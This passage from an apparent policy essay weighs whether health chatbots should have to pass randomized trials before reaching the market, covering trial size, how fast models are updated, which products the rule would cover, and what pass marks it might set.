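$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.015 \times 0.985\big]}{(0.020-0.015)^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

That is over 21,000 patients in all, more than twice as many as in the Kenyan trial, and randomizing by clinician would raise the number further. Requiring proof of better health would keep most products off the market for years, including some that help.

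Models also change faster than researchers can publish. By the time the Oxford team published, 16 months after it finished recruiting, newer models had replaced all three it had tested. A company could run and report a trial much faster than academics publishing in a journal, but it couldn't repeat the trial for every small update. US medical device law partly addresses this problem by letting a maker get the FDA's advance approval for a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. A chatbot developer could similarly rerun benchmarks after small updates and repeat the user trial only after replacing the underlying model.

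The most serious difficulty is deciding which products the rule would cover. If it applied only to products sold for health, a company could drop the health label, and perhaps the safeguards that came with it, while people went on asking its general chatbot about chest pain. If it applied to every chatbot that can discuss illness, it would cover nearly all of them, including models that anyone can download. The rule could instead cover products that connect to medical records or advise people how urgently to seek care, whatever the company calls them. That would include ChatGPT Health and exclude chatbots that can discuss illness but do neither of these things.

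Delaying a product also does harm if it would have helped people who can't easily see a doctor. For the models it tested, the Oxford trial gives little support either to that argument or to the claim that keeping them off the market would have led to better choices about care.

Lawmakers would also have to set a pass mark. If people using a model had to do at least as well as people using their usual sources, the three models would have failed on naming relevant conditions, because the control group did better. On choosing the right level of care, the result would depend on the burden of proof. A company required to rule out a loss of five points would have needed a slightly larger trial.
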